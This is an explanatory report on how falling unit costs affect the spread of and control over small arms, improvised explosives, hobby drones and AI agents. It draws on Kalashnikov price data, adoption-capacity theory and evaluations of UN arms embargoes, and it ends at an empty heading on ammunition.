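# Falling costs and the spread of weapons and AI agents: what small arms, improvised explosives and hobby drones show about control

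## Cost, spread and control: the terms needed

Arms control developed around weapons that few countries could make, such as warships, missiles and nuclear warheads. But an assault rifle, a home-made bomb or a small drone costs far less than a tank, and *armed groups* (organised bodies outside the state that use weapons, such as rebels, militias, terrorists and cartels) have adopted all three. AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own are getting cheaper too. When a dangerous capability becomes cheap, can governments and companies still control its *spread* (the growth in the number of groups or people who hold it and can use it), and if so, how?

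The best-known cheap weapon is the Kalashnikov or AK-47, an automatic rifle of Soviet design from the 1940s. Hammes (2020), *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, reviews a history of such weapons by the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin and attributes the rifle's success to its being light, simple and very reliable, which let small insurgent units match government troops in close fights. Factories in the Warsaw Pact states, Egypt and China supplied it to legal and illegal markets. Improvised explosives are bombs that armed groups build from commercial or salvaged materials. In the 2000s they repeatedly caught well-equipped armies off guard. Hobby drones are small remote-controlled aircraft that shops sell to photographers and enthusiasts. In 2017 the jihadist group Islamic State flew shop-bought and home-made drones against Iraqi forces, and by Hammes's account 70 missions in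 one day almost stopped those forces from moving. Hobby drones and many of the materials in improvised explosives are *dual-use goods*, products with a large lawful market that people can also use for harm.

An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Under *hosted access*, the model runs on its developer's servers, and the developer can monitor and refuse requests. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) and run a private copy that the developer cannot monitor. Kyle Chan notes in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* that several hundred dollars buys the use of frontier models, the most advanced of their day, with agentic abilities. Chan lists cyberattacks, impersonation and help with planning violence among the possible misuses.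 In the same collection, Zheng Lefeng writes that states could keep nuclear weapons from terrorists largely by guarding a few critical materials, whereas AI is commercial, widely distributed and easy to copy.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an *access effect*, in which more actors can afford to build or run an AI capability as the computing power it needs falls. The *adaptation buffer* is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, during which defenders can prepare. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the success of society's protective measures depends on a similar interval, between when a laboratory tells governments about a dangerous capability and when malicious actors obtain it.

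### Unit cost and full cost of use

*Unit cost* is the price of one more item, such as a Kalashnikov, a hobby drone or a completed AI task. *Full cost of use* is the unit cost plus the skill, organisation, time and risk of arrest involved in using the item to cause harm. Headlines about cheap weapons are nearly always about unit cost, which can fall a long way without much effect on the full cost.

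In an invented example, a group wants one device, which sells for $1,000. Training a member to use it costs $15,000, and organisation and preparation cost another $14,000. There is also a one-in-ten chance that the police catch the group, a loss that its leaders value at $700,000, so the risk adds an expected $70,000. The full cost is $100,000. If the price of the device falls to $100 and nothing else changes, the full cost falls by only 0.9%, to $99,100. The percentage fall in full cost equals the percentage fall in price multiplied by the price's original share of the full cost, here 90% of 1%.

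But if the same group wants 100 devices and its other costs stay the same, the total cost falls from $199,000 to $109,000, or by about 45%. Cheap hardware therefore helps groups most when they have already paid for the skill and want many devices, and it helps a newcomer who wants a single device least.

A tenfold fall in the cost of *training*, by contrast, would cut the newcomer's bill by 13.5%. AI agents differ from rifles here because skill is among the things they make cheaper. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, treat the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the product of the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of each attack. They judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise the rates of attempts and success by lowering knowledge barriers, while physical barriers to carrying out an attack still limit severity.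 They do not estimate the size of the effect, but they observe that human skill is what has passed from one conflict to another so far.

Economists have documented the gap between price and full cost in at least one real market. *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) draws on co-author Sudhir Venkatesh's interviews with gang members, gun brokers, thieves and others on the South Side of Chicago, where handguns had in effect been banned since 1982. Young gun owners there had paid $250 to $400, typically for low-quality pistols of makes that mostly sold for $50 to $100 on legal websites. Brokers charged $30 to $50 a deal and reported that 30–40% of their attempted deals fell through, because a supplier had no gun, the parties could not agree on a meeting place, or the broker suspected a police trap. Of 17 self-described regular thieves, only one could find a gun in less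 than a week. One young man paid $50 for ten bullets, when the same sum bought 500 rounds in a legal shop.

Cook and colleagues give two reasons why guns are hard to buy in the part of Chicago they studied. The trade is illegal, which makes it dangerous to advertise or deal with strangers, and there are few buyers and sellers. They estimate about 1,400 gun sales a year in the area, against at least 200,000 sales of cocaine, which is just as illegal but sells often enough for buyers and sellers to find each other. The interviewees were a convenience sample, and many wanted a gun for status. An insurgent army with a foreign supplier faces other obstacles, so the Chicago numbers do not apply to it, but the distinction between price and access does.

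Cronin's history of armed groups supports the same distinction. She lists cheapness as one of several features such groups look for in a weapon, along with accessibility, simplicity, effectiveness and ease of carrying and hiding. She also found that the great majority of 1,291 reported bombings in the dynamite era took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests ready access mattered, although factories and radical movements may both have clustered around industrial cities.

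### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that once others have seen a military innovation, its spread depends mainly on how much money and how much capacity for organisational change it requires of an adopter. He calls the first requirement "financial intensity" and the second "organisational capital". By a military innovation he means a change in how a force plans and fights, often but not always linked to a new technology. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) breaks the two requirements down. The money required depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the technology has a commercial market or only a military one. The organisational capital required depends on how far adoption disrupts the standing of the force's elites and what the force sees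 as its main task.

Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and reorganisation. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was committed to the battleship, so it first used carrier aircraft mainly as spotters. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* recounts that most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons require enormous sums but, on Horowitz's account, little reorganisation. The spread of information and experienced scientists lowered the cost of building them and allowed new states to acquire them. Even so, many states that could have built a bomb chose to rely on an alliance with the United States.

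Suicide bombing is the case closest to cheap weapons, since it takes little money but major organisational change. Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, argues that a group must recruit and train differently and accept the loss of its own members. Established organisations such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt the tactic, and the Colombian rebels of the FARC reportedly tried to and failed. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and willing members in the mid-1990s, yet it still sent operatives to the Lebanese movement Hezbollah to learn what Horowitz calls tacit knowledge, the practical know-how passed on in person. In his statistical comparison of terrorist groups, those founded more recently were more likely to adopt the tactic, which he interprets as a sign that young organisations adapt more easily.

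Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli dispute that reading. Their 2014 paper, *The spread of military innovations*, reworks the suicide-bombing case and concludes that it does not support the theory. They object to how Horowitz measured a group's age, a point they repeat in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*. He subtracted the founding year from 2006, so a group that lasted a single year in the early 1980s counts as more than twenty years old. Of the 41 adopters in his data on 233 groups, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some of these may have formed with the tactic already in mind. Gilli and Gilli's deeper objection is that Horowitz assumed every group had an interest in the tactic, and so counted every group that did not use it as unable to. They added a proxy for incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army a group faced. With this proxy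 included, Horowitz's key variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly strike fixed targets such as bases and police stations, so armoured vehicles are a poor guide to incentive. Gilli and Gilli concede that the proxy is imperfect.

Neither side disputes that the tactic was cheap and that most groups did not use it. Gilli and Gilli also accept that organisational demands slow the spread of other innovations, including drone warfare. It is still unclear how many of the groups that did not use the tactic were unable to, and how many did not want to. This matters for designing controls, because denying training or contacts has no effect on a group that never wanted the weapon.

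AI does not fit the theory neatly. In a 2018 article, Horowitz likened it to electricity or the combustion engine, an enabler with many applications, and noted that its costs are uneven. Training an advanced model takes expensive hardware, but the finished model is software, which takes far less computing power to run and spreads more easily. Commercial demand also speeds AI's spread, as it did for railways across the world in the nineteenth century.

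### Controls, and what counts as success

A *supply-side control* makes a capability scarcer, more expensive or harder to obtain. Examples are embargoes, licences for sellers and export limits. It needs a *control point*, a stage in supply where officials can enforce a rule because there are few suppliers or transactions are visible. The control point can be in the supply of equipment or materials used to make the dangerous thing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* notes that even if knowledge of how to make a pathogen became widespread, controls on laboratory equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders could still stop malicious people from making one. The usual weakness of supply-side control is *substitution*, a switch to another input, supplier or weapon when a rule restricts one.

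A *demand-side control* reduces how many people want a capability, as peace settlements can, or how much they gain from using it, as armour, hardened buildings and patched software can.

States have found it easier to agree on controls for physical weapons than for information technology. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, contrasts the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons with the informal arrangements on cyber operations, and expects advanced AI to be governed informally too. Autonomous weapons don't fit this pattern neatly, because they are physical but the only accord she lists for them is a political declaration.

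A control can be judged by whether it raises the price, reduces the number of users, or reduces harm. Researchers usually measure whichever they can get data on, and a control can succeed by one measure and fail by another. The best-developed explanation comes from research on illegal drugs. A National Academies volume reproduces Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter's formula, in which total harm equals the harmfulness of each use, times the intensity of use per user, times the prevalence of use. A control that reduces one factor may leave the others unchanged or increase them. For instance, making use safer may attract more users.

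A higher price reduces the number of buyers only if buyers are sensitive to price. If they are not, it increases what they spend, as Caulkins and Reuter (1997) point out in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*. If a price doubles and sales fall by a fifth, sellers take in 60% more money. Enforcement that makes buyers search longer does not have this side effect, and the Chicago police seem to have achieved something like it. They cracked down on gang leaders whenever officers found a gun, and because the gangs had larger profits from drugs to protect, they mostly stayed out of selling guns. The city's handgun ban, however, did not reduce the share of residents who owned guns.

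The number of users and the amount of harm can also move in opposite directions. Caulkins and Reuter compared two sets of American data on cocaine. The number of users fell sharply in household surveys, while cocaine cases in hospital emergency rooms rose sharply. Fewer than 4% of the past year's users had sought emergency help, so a growing minority of heavy users could push the cases up while many casual users stopped. *Redefining the Goals of National Drug Policy* (Reuter and Caulkins, 1995) accordingly treats a fall in use as usually, though not always, reducing harm.

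Weapons mostly harm people other than the user, unlike drugs, but the total harm is calculated in the same way. If a control halved the number of groups that fly armed drones but each remaining group flew three times as many missions, the total number of missions would rise by half. A count of owners can also overstate the danger, as it would in Chicago, where most of the young gun owners wanted to be seen with a gun, and fewer than one in ten of the young people without gang ties whom Venkatesh interviewed had ever learned to use one. Defences may also reduce deaths without disarming anybody.

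Harm is the measure that matters most to the public and the hardest to obtain. Caulkins and Reuter doubted that even perfect data would yield a single total for the harm drugs cause, because no common unit covers both a burglary and a battered child. Deaths from rifles and bombs are easier to add up. Misused AI agents are more likely to lead to fraud, computer intrusions and foiled plots, which again have no common unit.

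## Small arms: how price relates to supply and war

People often explain the spread of the Kalashnikov by its low price, but until the mid-2000s nobody had compiled that price across countries and years. The economist Phillip Killicoat did so in *Weaponomics* (2007), a World Bank working paper, and in *What Price the Kalashnikov?*, a chapter in the 2007 yearbook of the Small Arms Survey, a Geneva research centre. He asked why the rifle costs more in some places than others, and whether cheap rifles make civil war more likely.

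### The price record

Killicoat collected the prices, in US dollars, that buyers outside government paid or were quoted for a single rifle from the Kalashnikov family, which has more than 30 variants. Over half came from an archive on the illicit trade maintained by the Norwegian Initiative on Small Arms Transfers. Field researchers, the US firearms bureau and an investigative journalist supplied most of the rest. He sorted the prices into four five-year periods from 1986 to 2005 and kept one price for each country in each period. This gave him 326 observations from 115 countries, or 44% of the possible country-period combinations.

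The average price was $471, but prices ranged from $12 in Angola in the early 1990s to $6,000 in Japan a few years later. Africa was the cheapest region, averaging $156. The average was $303 in the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, $520 in the Americas, $631 in Asia, $869 in the Middle East and $927 in Western Europe.

Before adjusting for inflation, the world average price rose over these twenty years. It was $402 in 1986–90, $393 in 1991–95, $538 in 1996–2000 and $495 in 2001–05. US consumer prices rose by roughly half over the same years, so the average fell by about a fifth in real terms. The mix of countries also changed, because Killicoat had no Western European prices for the first period and 34 for the later ones. His table has 43 countries with a price in both the first and last periods. Their average rose from $398 to $455 before inflation, with the price falling in 21 countries,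 rising in 20 and staying the same in two.

In Africa, by contrast, the average price fell from $226 to $107 across the 17 countries that Killicoat classes as African and that have prices for both periods. Prices fell in 14 of those countries, including Uganda, from $500 to $86, and Mozambique, from $160 to $30. Falling prices may therefore help explain the rifle's presence in Africa, where it was already cheap, but they cannot explain its presence elsewhere.

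The series also starts almost forty years after the Kalashnikov went into production in 1947, so it cannot show what the first insurgents to adopt the rifle paid, though many paid nothing. Killicoat attributes the rifle's dominance partly to the absence of copyright on the design and partly to the large caches that the Soviet Union gave to friendly governments and rebels. Once armies and armed groups were used to the weapon, switching to another was costly, so it stayed dominant.

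### A stock that lasts for decades

The price of a rifle depends mostly on how many old rifles are available to the buyer. A rifle selling for $12 cannot have come straight from a factory. Killicoat cites an estimate that a copy costs about $40 to make in China, and a price of about $180 each for Russian rifles bought by the thousand. In his dataset, 92% of the weapons were second-hand.

The stock of small arms is so large that a limit on new production would take a generation to make rifles scarce. Killicoat gives a range of 50 to 100 million Kalashnikov-type rifles, among an estimated 875 million firearms of all kinds. Small Arms Survey's *Global Development and Production of Self-loading Service Rifles* puts the total output of military self-loading rifles since 1896 at some 175 million, probably an underestimate, and notes that examples from the 1930s and 1940s still turn up in conflict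 zones. *Measuring the Scope and Scale of Illicit Arms Trafficking* (Vázquez del Mercado, Scaturro and Goodwin, 2025) cites estimates that annual purchases of new small arms equal only about 1% of the number already in circulation. At that rate, a ten-year halt in all factory sales would leave the stock only about a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been.

Old rifles move from one conflict to the next. The United States sent 30,000 M-16 rifles to the Salvadoran authorities during the Central American civil wars. Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues report that many are still in circulation and that the gangs Mara Salvatrucha and Barrio 18 have used them.

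Age has little effect on the price of a rifle, as *The Price of Civil War* (Bahadur, 2022) showed in Somalia. Bahadur's field researchers catalogued 425 weapons, nearly all of them assault rifles, in 13 places in 2020 and 2021. The Russian rifles, none made after 1988, averaged $1,452, while the Chinese ones, some made as recently as 2020, averaged $1,459. Buyers believe that the Russian rifles are better made, and some dealers stamp false Russian markings on others. An armed group can use such a rifle for years and then resell it for much of what it paid, so the real cost of holding a rifle is lower than its price.

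### What raises and lowers the price

To explain the differences between countries, Killicoat used a textbook model of demand and supply. Demand for rifles falls with their price *P* and rises with income *I* and with the motivation to own one, *M*. Supply rises with price and falls with the cost that regulation imposes on sellers, *R*, and with other supply costs such as transport, *S*:

Quantity demanded = a − bP + cI + dM

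Quantity supplied = e + fP − gR − hS

In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives the price:

P = (a − e + cI + dM + gR + hS) / (b + f)

All the lower-case letters except *a* and *e* are positive, so the price should rise with income, motivation, regulation and supply costs. Killicoat had no figures for the number of rifles sold, so he could estimate only the last equation, not demand and supply separately. He cautioned that the sign of each effect is more informative than its size.

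None of the four determinants is directly observable, and Killicoat used *proxies*, measurable quantities that should move with them. This is what he found when he compared countries and periods:

| Determinant | Proxy | Relation to rifle price |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Income per head | Higher price, weak evidence |
| Motivation | Past income growth, share of young men, outbreak of civil war, homicide rate | None significant |
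| Regulation | Effectiveness of government | Higher price |
| | Democratic accountability | Higher price, weak evidence |
| | Law and order | Not significant |
| | Porous borders (location in Africa) | Lower price |
| Supply costs | Neighbours' military spending | Lower price |
| | The country's own military spending | Not significant |
| | Battle deaths in past civil wars | Lower price |
| | Soviet collapse (1991–95) | Not significant |
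| | Distance from Moscow | Higher price |

Of the influences on price, effective government had the most direct bearing on control. Most countries have laws on small arms, but some are better able to enforce them than others. A competent bureaucracy makes illegal selling riskier, so sellers charge more. Neighbours' military spending also affected the price. Killicoat suggests this is because governments sometimes arm rebels in a rival state next door, and because corrupt soldiers sell weapons from official stores or raiders steal them. Past wars lower the price because they leave rifles behind.

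The result on borders deserves less confidence. Killicoat had no measure of how porous a border is, so he used a variable for whether a country is in Africa, where states have 3.4 neighbours on average, compared with 2.1 elsewhere. It also picks up anything else that African countries share. He puts the African discount at about $200 after allowing for income and the other factors, but the regressions in his annexe give between $290 and $390. Rifles are clearly cheaper in Africa, but tighter borders might not raise their price.

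Killicoat found that Kalashnikov prices fell by about $41 in 1991–95, too little to distinguish from chance. He argues that clients of both superpowers had been reselling their weapons throughout the Cold War, so the Soviet collapse changed less than people assume. But his result doesn't rule out the common belief, popularised by the film *Lord of War*, that the collapse flooded the world with cheap Kalashnikovs, because he had only one earlier period to compare with, and only 45 prices from it.

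Killicoat found no effect of motivation on price, probably because of the proxies he used. An economic slump, for instance, may lead more people to want a gun and more people to try selling one, and the two effects on price could cancel out. He did not conclude that motivation is unimportant. Even the fullest versions of the model explain less than a fifth of the variation in rifle prices.

### Iraq and Lebanon: when demand takes over

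In Iraq, a surge in supply lowered the price of Kalashnikovs and a surge in demand then raised it, all within three years, according to Killicoat and C. J. Chivers, a *New York Times* correspondent. Before the American-led invasion of 2003, a Kalashnikov cost $80 to $150. Saddam Hussein's government had left caches of rifles around the country so that citizens could resist the invaders, but people hoarded and sold them, and traders seized other stockpiles when the army collapsed. The price dropped to $50 to $80. Then Iraqis began buying rifles for protection, crime and fighting. By 2006 a basic model with a wooden stock cost $400 to $800, and a short-barrelled version with a folding stock, associated with Osama bin Laden, cost $700 to $1,500.

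In the model, looting lowers supply costs, so the price falls and more rifles are sold. The later fear and fighting increase motivation, so the price rises and more rifles are again sold. The midpoint of the price range fell from $115 to $65 and then rose to $600, but the model predicts growing private sales in both phases. Killicoat and Chivers add that foreign troops were restricting supply from neighbouring countries, which would also raise the price but reduce sales. Without a count of rifles, nobody can tell from the price how much of the rise was due to demand and how much to the troops. A high price is evidence of successful control only if demand has stayed the same.

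Iraq also shows a weakness in the dataset, which gives a single price of $150 for 2001–05, although the price there collapsed and then began to climb steeply in those years.

For its second study, *Price Watch* (2013), the Small Arms Survey recruited local people with access to arms dealers to record prices in Lebanon, Pakistan and Somalia from February 2011 to September 2012. The Syrian uprising began in March 2011, and Syrians crossed into Lebanon to buy weapons. The price of a Kalashnikov there rose from $975 in February 2011 to $1,925 by November. An index of Lebanese weapon prices had a correlation of 0.81 with monthly deaths in Syria, where 1 is a perfect match, and an index of ammunition prices had a correlation of 0.93. The researchers found no such correlation in Pakistan, though the conflict there was years old when they began.

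The Lebanese correlations come from only 16 observations of series that mostly rose together, which tends to inflate them. The timing is more informative, because the Lebanese Kalashnikov had already almost doubled in price by November 2011, when Syrian deaths began to rise steeply after being roughly stable. Buyers seem to have paid more because they expected war, although Lebanese pressure on dealers and tighter border controls also pushed prices up.

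The same study describes a case where a cheap rifle was a bad buy. In Lebanon, the price of the FN FAL, a Belgian-designed rifle, fell from $1,400 in early 2012 to $775 that September, while its ammunition rose to three times its late-2011 price. In Syria a single cartridge reached $3, and fighters reportedly considered the rifle useless. Buyers appear to have switched to the M16, whose price rose. This substitution followed the full cost of use, including ammunition, and not just the price of the rifle.

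### Do cheap rifles lead to war?

Killicoat's most quoted finding is that lower Kalashnikov prices went with a higher risk of civil war breaking out, after allowing for other factors. He added the price of a Kalashnikov to a well-known statistical model by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, which predicts outbreaks from factors such as income, economic growth and natural resources. He reasoned that rifles are the main equipment of a rebellion, so would-be rebels can take a low price as a sign that equipment will not hold them back. According to Small Arms Survey's chapter, a 10% rise in the world average price would reduce the risk of civil conflict by about 0.5%.

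The chapter does not specify whether the 0.5% reduction means 0.5% of the existing risk or half a percentage point. A civil war began in about 6% of the country-periods in Killicoat's sample. If the reduction is 0.5% of the existing risk, a 10% rise in price lowers the risk from 6% to 5.97% per five years. Across the 208 countries and territories on his list, that is one war fewer in roughly 80 years. If it is half a percentage point, the risk falls to 5.5%, which is about one war fewer every five years.

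An endnote compares the effect with that of a 0.5% increase in income per head. It does not define the unit, but the comparison makes the relative reading much more plausible. If a 0.5% increase in income cut a 6% risk by half a percentage point, a 6% increase, or two or three good years of growth, would eliminate the risk, which is not credible. On the relative reading, doubling the price of every Kalashnikov in the world would cut the risk of war by about a twentieth, if the effect is linear. Killicoat notes that the effect is larger in some regions than in others, but the world average is small.

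War could also lower rifle prices, or some third factor could cause both low prices and war. A country that has just had a war has plenty of cheap rifles and is also more likely to have another. Weak government lowers the price and makes rebellion easier. A neighbour that is arming rebels both lowers the price and helps to start the war. Killicoat reports that he applied several statistical techniques to isolate the effect of price, and that the finding held. But he had little data. Using all ten of Collier and Hoeffler's variables would have left him with 106 observations, so he dropped some of the variables, and each omission leaves more room for a hidden common cause. His prices also combine different weapons. In Pakistan in September 2012, according to *Price Watch*, a reportedly Russian Kalashnikov cost from about $760 second-hand to almost $1,900 new, and a local copy cost $140.

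The 2013 study could not test the finding, because all the conflicts near its markets had begun before its price data did. Its prices and those from other sources show that a war can continue without cheap weapons. Killicoat's figure for Somalia in 2001–05 was $160. Small Arms Survey's average for Mogadishu in 2011–12 was $731, and Bahadur's average for the country in 2020–21 was $1,422. The jihadist group al-Shabaab kept fighting throughout the second rise. The surveys covered different towns and used different methods, so the ninefold increase is only approximate. Bahadur thinks the government's crackdown on open arms markets in Mogadishu after 2011 was one likely cause. He also cites a report that the price there temporarily dropped from $1,350 to $700 in 2018, when looters emptied a training base run by the United Arab Emirates. Much the same thing happened in Iraq in 2003, and it suggests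 why the security of government stockpiles matters.

Later economists have mostly studied arms imports instead of prices, with better methods for separating cause from effect. Magesan and Swee (2018), in *Out of the ashes, into the fire*, came closest to testing the effect of cost. They combined changes in the cost of American weapons caused by US inflation, which were unrelated to politics in the buying country, with how often each of 191 countries had bought such weapons in the past. They found that purchases made civil war more likely and political repression less likely. Gallea (2023), in *Weapons and war*, used the fact that exporters' own involvement in wars affects how much they ship to regular customers, and found that arms imports increase internal conflict in Africa.

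*The build-up of coercive capacities* (Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues, 2018) covers arms imports and civil war in 137 countries between 1949 and 2013. Governments that expect a rebellion buy weapons, so imports can come before a war without causing it. The study deals with this partly by using imports of weapons that are of no use in a civil war, which should reflect a government's general habit of buying arms and not its fear of rebels. It concludes that imports do not cause civil war by themselves but significantly raise the risk in countries where other conditions already favour one. The newest study, Balestra and Caruso's *Arms Import and Civil Conflict Onset* (2026), covers 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2022 and finds that conflict is more likely to break out after unusually large deliveries.

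These last two studies count major weapons that governments buy, such as tanks and aircraft. Rebels usually start with small arms, so the results are only limited direct evidence about cheap rifles. They do make it more believable that the supply of weapons has some effect on whether wars start, and Pamp and colleagues' finding fits a small average effect concentrated in countries already at risk.

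*Transmission of Violence through Arms Trade Networks* (2021) argues that a change in one conflict alters the world small-arms market and, through it, the fighting elsewhere. It reports that countries with civil wars accounted for $8 billion of the $31.7 billion in legal small-arms imports outside the United States between 1992 and 2013. Killicoat had found something similar on a regional scale. On average, prices rise when a war begins and fall when it ends, and the surplus then keeps rifles cheap in neighbouring countries for some time. A peace settlement can therefore make weapons easier to obtain in those countries, unless someone collects or locks up the rifles first.

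## Controls on finished weapons: embargoes, stockpiles and portable missiles

Because rifles outlast the wars governments bought them for, controls on finished weapons focus on movement and storage. An arms embargo, the best-studied control on movement, forbids supplying weapons to a particular country or group. Stockpile programmes guard or destroy weapons that armies already hold. Embargoes and stockpile programmes should both work better on shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles than on rifles, because far fewer factories make the missiles and governments hold nearly all of them.

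### How an embargo is meant to work

The broadest embargoes come from the UN Security Council. A mandatory embargo obliges every UN member to stop weapons from reaching the target, while compliance with a voluntary one is optional. The Council imposed two mandatory embargoes between 1945 and 1989, on Rhodesia and South Africa, and 27 between 1990 and 2006, according to *United Nations Arms Embargoes* (Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman, 2007), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and Uppsala University. Some embargoes cover a whole country, others cover only rebel groups within a country, and one applies to al-Qaeda wherever it operates.

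The UN has no customs service, so each member state has to enforce a UN arms embargo through its own export licences, border checks and courts. A committee of Security Council members oversees most embargoes, and panels of experts have investigated breaches since about 2000. *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny* (Vorrath, 2024) explains that embargoes are meant to limit a party's ability to use force, whereas most other sanctions work through economic damage.

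In a supply-and-demand model, an embargo raises the seller's costs. Smugglers have to pay for false papers and bribes, risk losing the cargo, and pass some of the cost on to buyers. Buyers with enough money can still get weapons. Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman concluded that the embargoes in West Africa never made small arms and ammunition expensive enough to push the warring parties into a lasting settlement.

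### Where embargoes leak

Some governments ignore UN arms embargoes, including governments that voted for them. The Security Council's five permanent members are home to the companies with the highest arms revenues. Fruchart and colleagues counted 21 times between 1990 and 2006 that the Council, or one of those five members, publicly threatened an embargo. In nine cases at least one permanent member went on supplying the target after the threat, and in seven at least one openly opposed the embargo. The researchers judged only five of the threats credible.

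Breaches of the arms embargo on Libya were well known. The UN Security Council banned arms transfers into and out of the country in 2011. UN experts later found that the United Arab Emirates and Jordan had made most of the deliveries to General Khalifa Haftar's forces, and that Turkey was arming the rival government in Tripoli. At a conference in Berlin in January 2020, many of the countries involved promised to respect the embargo, which they were already obliged to do. Vorrath reports clear indications that the deliveries were continuing soon after the meeting.

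Other suppliers hide the real buyer. Arms exporters normally ask for an end-user certificate, an official document that names the final recipient, and brokers forge or misuse these certificates. In 2000 the Liberian president Charles Taylor, whose country was under embargo, tried to buy two helicopter gunships from Kyrgyzstan. A broker in Guinea supplied Guinean certificates and arranged a stop in Slovakia for "minor repairs". One helicopter reportedly left Slovakia in August 2000, but Slovakia detained the other in February 2001. The next month Moldova's security services stopped the same broker from sending Taylor two transport helicopters. Fruchart and colleagues credit these interceptions to national security services and not to UN monitors, although the UN panel's investigations exposed the brokers' methods.

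Neighbouring countries matter most to an embargo, because weapons can cross a long land border without papers. UN experts repeatedly reported that Rwanda and Uganda supplied armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Governments that do this seldom face consequences, though the Security Council did impose sanctions on Liberia in 2001 for arming rebels in Sierra Leone, and on Eritrea in 2009 for supporting armed groups in Somalia. The committees that oversee embargoes decide by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. When Rwanda sat on the Council in 2013–14, the committee on the Congo almost stopped working.

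Bove and Böhmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, looked for signs of smuggling through neighbouring countries in the trade records of 164 countries from 1960 to 2018. They compared changes in the arms imports of countries bordering a war zone under embargo with changes in those of countries bordering a war zone without one, because any country next to a war may buy weapons for fear that the fighting will spread. Once a mandatory embargo was in place, the target's recorded imports fell and its neighbours' imports rose. Smuggling through neighbours would produce this pattern, but so might exporters who lose one customer and sell more to the countries next door. Bove and Böhmelt acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of weapons crossing a border.

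Exemptions can also weaken an embargo. Many embargoes now ban supplies to rebels but allow the recognised government to import weapons, often on condition that a UN committee is notified first. Those weapons can still reach armed groups. The Libyan authorities that took over in 2011 depended on militias for security, so weapons delivered to them ended up with armed groups. In the Central African Republic, most of the armed groups' equipment in the mid-2010s apparently came from state arsenals. Governments also evade the reporting rules. UN experts found that more than 2,000 tons of military material had reached the Congolese army irregularly between January 2018 and their 2020 report. Congolese documents recorded some payments for military equipment and training as purchases of agricultural goods.

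Finally, an embargo does nothing about weapons already in the country. Before the 1991 embargo on Yugoslavia, the federal army and the republics' territorial forces together had 2.3 million rifles, and the country had a substantial arms industry. Serb forces had the best access to these arms and reportedly supported the embargo, while the republics seeking independence had to rely more on smugglers. Yugoslavia's factories and depots later supplied other embargoed countries.

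### What the evaluations found

In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes*, Brzoska (2008) analysed 74 embargoes from 1990 to 2005. About 30% (some 22) had a notable effect on the target's pattern of arms imports. Far fewer changed the policy that had provoked the embargo, and embargoes rarely did so by themselves. Multilateral embargoes did better than those imposed by a single country. Brzoska also measured how satisfied the initiating governments were. Because governments give up little by imposing an arms embargo, they can see even a leaky one as a success. This may help explain why the UN has imposed more arms embargoes than any other kind of sanction.

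Klomp (2025), in *Can Arms Embargoes Stop the Weapon Transfers to Target States?*, combined more than 150 estimates from earlier studies. On average, embargoes reduced arms transfers to the target by a small but statistically significant amount, though the estimates varied widely. Comprehensive, mandatory embargoes imposed by several states substantially reduced transfers of major conventional arms, especially in the first year.

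An effect that is strongest at the start suggests that suppliers take time to find new routes, a possibility Fruchart and colleagues had raised. By contrast, Brzoska found that the link between an embargo and a change in the target's policy grew stronger the longer the embargo lasted. This could mean that pressure accumulates, but a long embargo also gives a war more time to end for other reasons.

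The statistical evidence is best for the weapons that matter least to most armed groups. Klomp's strongest result concerns weapons such as tanks and aircraft, which are hard to hide. In West Africa, nearly all recorded violations involved small arms and ammunition, and there is hardly any public data on their delivery to rebels.

The Uppsala half of the 2007 study examined whether embargoed governments and groups behaved better. Its researchers scored each target every year, for example on how well it carried out a peace agreement or how much violence it committed. Behaviour improved in 25.2% of 127 yearly observations. Excluding those about nuclear programmes and international terrorism leaves 100, mostly on civil wars and contested governments. For these, the published percentages imply that behaviour improved in 20 of the 55 observations (36%) in which targets made little unauthorised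 use of neighbours' borders, and in nine of the other 45 (20%). This difference is significant only at the looser 90% level. The difference was smaller for UN monitoring, with improvement in 32% of observations with monitoring and about 26% of those without.

These figures do not measure the effect of embargoes, because there was no comparison group of similar conflicts without an embargo. Neighbours may also close their borders when a war is already dying down. A change of leader may matter more than embargoes or border closures, since seven of the 12 sudden or forced changes came with better behaviour.

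Vorrath's study of Somalia, Libya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic draws on the reports of UN expert panels from 2016 to 2022, which show that the warring parties in all four countries still had access to weapons, sometimes in large quantities. The study does not try to measure the embargoes' effectiveness, and these findings don't prove that the embargoes had no effect, because the panels record breaches and cannot count the deliveries that sellers decided not to risk. Vorrath also describes how the Security Council can use embargoes for a purpose that has little to do with making weapons scarce. It can offer to relax an embargo if a government improves its control of its own weapons, as it did with Somalia from 2013 until it lifted the embargo on the government in December 2023. It cannot make the same offer to rebels, because a peace process aims to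 disarm them.

### Ammunition

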